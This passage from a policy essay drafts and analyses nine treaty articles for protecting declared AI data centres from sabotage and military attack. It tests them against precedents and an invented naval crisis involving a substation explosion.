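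> Article 2. No party shall carry out, encourage or assist any act intended to damage a protected site, or to alter its software or data, by any means. Each party shall make such acts a crime if they interrupt, or could interrupt, the site's work.

The words "or could do so" follow the French text of the 1884 convention, and they would make a saboteur liable even if backups kept the site running. The words "by any means" would cover attacks that the Terrorist Bombings Convention misses because it applies only to certain weapons. The 1988 agreement does not mention cyberattacks, and Mehmood proposes a separate instrument to ban them. The host state's ordinary law can deal with carelessness, since local police can already act against someone whose digger cuts a power line on land.

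Spying makes the article difficult to draft. An intruder who copies files and one who is preparing to corrupt a training run may use the same tools, and the victim often cannot tell which it has caught. No major power will promise to stop spying on its rivals' AI projects, and MAIM's supporters even regard such spying as stabilising. The article therefore has to apply only once an intruder alters something, which may be too late to prevent the damage.

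> Article 3. The state where the site stands has the first right to try a suspect. A party that finds a suspect on its territory shall extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. It shall report the outcome to the other parties within a year. This article applies to members of armed forces.

Cable law left trials to flag states and made no one responsible for asking what those states had done, so the article requires a report. Giving the host state priority also avoids the kind of dispute that divided the Finnish courts. The 1999 protocol on cultural property is a precedent for including soldiers, though it exempts soldiers from states that have not joined it.

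Governments may well delete the last sentence, because it exposes their own pilots and hackers to foreign courts. Even if they keep it, Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, so prosecuting a saboteur who gets home would be left to the government that ordered the sabotage. The article would mainly catch freelancers and people who flee to a third country.

### War and military customers

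> Article 4. Articles 1 and 2 apply in armed conflict. A site loses protection only while it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The attacker shall give 48 hours' warning. Sites in states that are not at war keep their protection.

Article XV of the 1884 convention shows that if the text leaves war out, the protection disappears when the danger is greatest. The exception here comes from Article 56 and the warning from the 1999 protocol. The last sentence addresses a problem that UNIDIR raises. An army can run its software in data centres spread across neutral countries, so an enemy that wants to cut it off may feel compelled to strike far from the fighting.

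Commanders would rightly object that 48 hours is long enough to copy a military model to another site, but if the army leaves, the site stops being a target and its civilian customers keep their service. But the attacker gains little from this, so it may ignore the warning rule when the stakes are high. The exception is also open to abuse. For example, Russia's Defence Ministry could invoke Article 4 with the claims it already makes about Ukrainian data centres.

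> Article 5. No party shall run intelligence analysis, operational planning, targeting or weapons control in a protected site. The operator shall certify compliance each year.

Cables could never meet such a condition because nobody can separate a cable's military traffic from the rest, but a data centre's operator knows who its customers are. SMEX wants regulation and operators' own policies to create a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses. The duty to take precautions against the effects of attacks already supports this separation.

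The obstacle is that modern armies depend on commercial cloud companies. UNIDIR describes these companies as the only ones able to manage computing on the scale armies want, and expects their role to grow. General-purpose AI adds another problem, since one running copy of a model may answer a student's question and then an intelligence analyst's. The certificate would rest on what customers tell the operator, and a defence ministry may tell it little. The list of forbidden uses leaves out payroll, medical records and logistics so that a site can handle ordinary government business without losing its protection, but an enemy might still call logistics a military use.

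### Lists, notices and inspectors

> Article 6. On 1 January each year the parties shall exchange confidential lists of their declared AI sites. Protection covers all equipment that serves a site within 5 km of the listed point.

Cable companies publish charts of their routes so that ships can avoid the cables, and accept that saboteurs can read the charts too. A critic of the 1988 agreement argued that its lists could help an aggressor who saw a brief chance to strike first. Mehmood replies that blurred coordinates are useless for aiming weapons. Satellites can find a large AI campus anyway, but blurred coordinates are still useful there because a 5 km circle protects the site's substations without naming them.

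Any large campus that a government leaves off the list of protected sites will look like a military site or one that exceeds the limits, and a frightened rival may target it first. Governments might therefore list every campus, which would leave inspections as the only way to tell which ones qualify. Visible signs would add little protection. States may mark dams with three orange circles and monuments with blue shields, but a missile that flies to stored coordinates cannot detect these signs.

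> Article 7. A party shall notify the others within 12 hours if it suspects deliberate damage to a protected site, or if its own forces may have struck one by mistake.

The second duty is based on the Kirana Hills case, where an immediate message from India, even a short one, might have reassured Pakistan more than a speech the following year. The cable conventions contain no such duty. Resistance to Article 7 would come mainly from operators and governments that do not want a rival to learn that an AI project has stalled. The notice could therefore give only the place, time and suspicion, and omit the extent of the damage. Rivals would still learn something from it, for example that a secret operation had worked.

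> Article 8. If any party asks, the host shall admit two experts from a roster that the parties agree on in advance. The experts shall examine the damaged equipment and report on the cause within ten days.

Article X of the 1884 convention let a foreign navy collect evidence, as the Americans did on the Novorossiysk. At a data centre only the host can collect it, and a rival may not believe the host's account. An agreement could provide for outside experts, who would make the findings credible. They would report on how the equipment failed and leave governments to decide who was responsible.

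India's refusal of even a contact clause shows how quickly governments suspect a disguised inspection. The fear is reasonable at an AI site, where a visitor might see the cooling design or how the chips are arranged. Experts can examine a burnt transformer in the yard without entering the data halls, but the evidence of a corrupted training run is in the logs, and no developer will show those to people a rival has approved. Article 8 would therefore work for bombs and fires but not for the sabotage that is easiest to hide.

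> Article 9. Each party shall decide within 14 days on permits and export licences for the power, cooling and network equipment needed to restore a protected site. This article does not apply to AI chips.

Cable owners in the Yokohama zone cooperate partly because any of them may need the shared repair ships. But help with data centres would go mostly one way, to whichever country had been attacked. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it will not promise to help China replace a destroyed cluster. The article therefore leaves chips out, although they may be the largest loss. It would still be useful for a public cloud site with burnt power equipment.

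### An explosion during a naval standoff

In this invented crisis, the navies of states A and B have faced each other in a disputed strait for six days. At 2.10 am a transformer explodes at a substation 3 km from A's largest declared AI campus. The campus loses power and the training run stops. The developers last saved a copy of the model four hours earlier, so little work is lost, but the run cannot restart until the transformer is replaced. Nobody claims responsibility. A's intelligence service thinks B did it but has no proof.

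Under Articles 1 and 6, B cannot argue that the substation was an ordinary piece of the grid, because it is inside the circle. Article 7 requires A to send a notice by 2.10 pm. B replies that it had no part in the explosion, as it would whether or not it was responsible. The reply still has some value, as India's did in 1998. It commits B in front of the other parties and gives A's leaders a reason to wait for an answer to a question they have formally asked.

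Under Article 8, A or B can call in the experts, who need two days to arrive. They look for traces of explosive and ask the grid company for its tests of the transformer's oil, because faults inside a transformer usually leave gases in the oil for some time before it fails. Suppose the tests show acetylene rising for five months, a sign of electrical arcing. The explosion then looks like the result of a fault, and the experts can tell both governments so by about the fifth day. If the company had deposited its test records under seal before the crisis, both governments could have had the answer on the first day. The parties could add that requirement at little expense.

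The agreement helps much less if the oil was normal and the fire destroyed all the other evidence. The experts then report on the tenth day that they cannot determine the cause. The two fleets are within sight of each other during those ten days, and A's navy may have acted before the report arrives.

Suppose instead that the experts find explosives. Police trace them to two people, one of whom has fled to state C. Article 3 obliges C to extradite this suspect or open a case, and a trial might reveal who paid. If the suspect is a citizen of B and has returned there instead, B's prosecutors will probably find the evidence insufficient. A could accuse B of breaking Article 2 but would have trouble proving it.

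B might also claim that the campus was processing satellite images for A's fleet. A would produce the operator's certificate under Article 5. B could not check the certificate, and would not believe it if B's spies had reported otherwise. If fighting began on the fourth day, Article 4 would keep the promise in force, and B would have to give 48 hours' warning before striking the campus. A government convinced that the campus was directing missiles at its ships would probably not wait that long.

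Article 9 applies last. State C has a spare transformer of the right voltage and must decide on the export licence within 14 days. Transport and installation take a few more weeks, but the whole process is still much faster than waiting for a new transformer. A rival that blew up the substation to gain time would gain much less, so quick repair may deter such attacks better than the threat of a trial.

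None of the nine articles covers what A may do if it sincerely believes that B broke the promise but the experts cannot determine whether it did. A could suspend its own promise, but that would put B's data centres at risk on suspicion alone. The agreement could allow suspension only after the experts have reported, which would at least stop it from collapsing as soon as one side suspected a breach.

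### Who could start it

The United States and China have the most compute to lose, and Axios reported in September 2026 that they had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Article 7 could go through that channel almost unchanged, and the two governments would not need to publish anything. But a promise between the two would not have covered any of the known 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine or Russia.

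Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure is close to the subject of Articles 7 and 8, but the announced subjects do not include attacks on data centres. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but not Ukraine or Iran. It works by consensus, so Russia could keep any criticism of its strikes out of the text.

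Negotiating through the UN would include every country. UNIDIR suggests using the UN's new Global Mechanism on information technology and security to discuss how to protect infrastructure shared by military and civilian users. Past efforts to protect nuclear sites are discouraging, though. According to Akhtar and Neog, diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament drafted provisions for a worldwide ban on attacking them in the early 1980s but got no further. The UN's nuclear agency called such a ban urgent in 1987. India and Pakistan, which had their own reasons to act quickly, signed a ban between themselves the next year.

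A few states could make a pledge without waiting for the rest, as the governments behind the New York Joint Statement on cables did. Countries that host other people's data, such as the Emirates and Bahrain, have an obvious interest in such a pledge. A pledge among friendly states would not restrain likely attackers, but the same states could also adopt Article 3 among themselves, which would leave saboteurs fewer countries to hide in.

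### Treaty or declaration?

Treaties are slow to take effect. The 1884 convention took four years to enter into force. India and Pakistan's agreement took just over two, and the two countries needed another year to exchange the first lists. AI sites may change more in that time than cables did in decades. In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

A government can bind itself legally by declaration alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A government could promise in the same way not to attack declared sites, and write the promise into its armed forces' orders. Mehmood argues that the 1988 agreement works partly like this, because commanders on either side would need their political leaders' permission to strike a nuclear site.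 But a declaration cannot oblige courts to extradite anyone, and a new government may find it easier to abandon than a treaty.

The nine articles are also much longer than the 1988 agreement, which has lasted. NTI concludes that such agreements should be simple, and Akhtar and Neog think the 1988 agreement's narrow scope was critical to its success. It would make sense to split the draft in two. The promise, the lists and the duty to notify (Articles 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7) could fit on two pages, and two rival governments could declare them within months. Trials, inspectors and repair could follow in a treaty among whichever states were willing. Article 5, on military workloads, is harder to place. If the short text omits it, an army may shelter its AI among protected civilian sites, but if the text includes it, the governments with the most compute may not sign.
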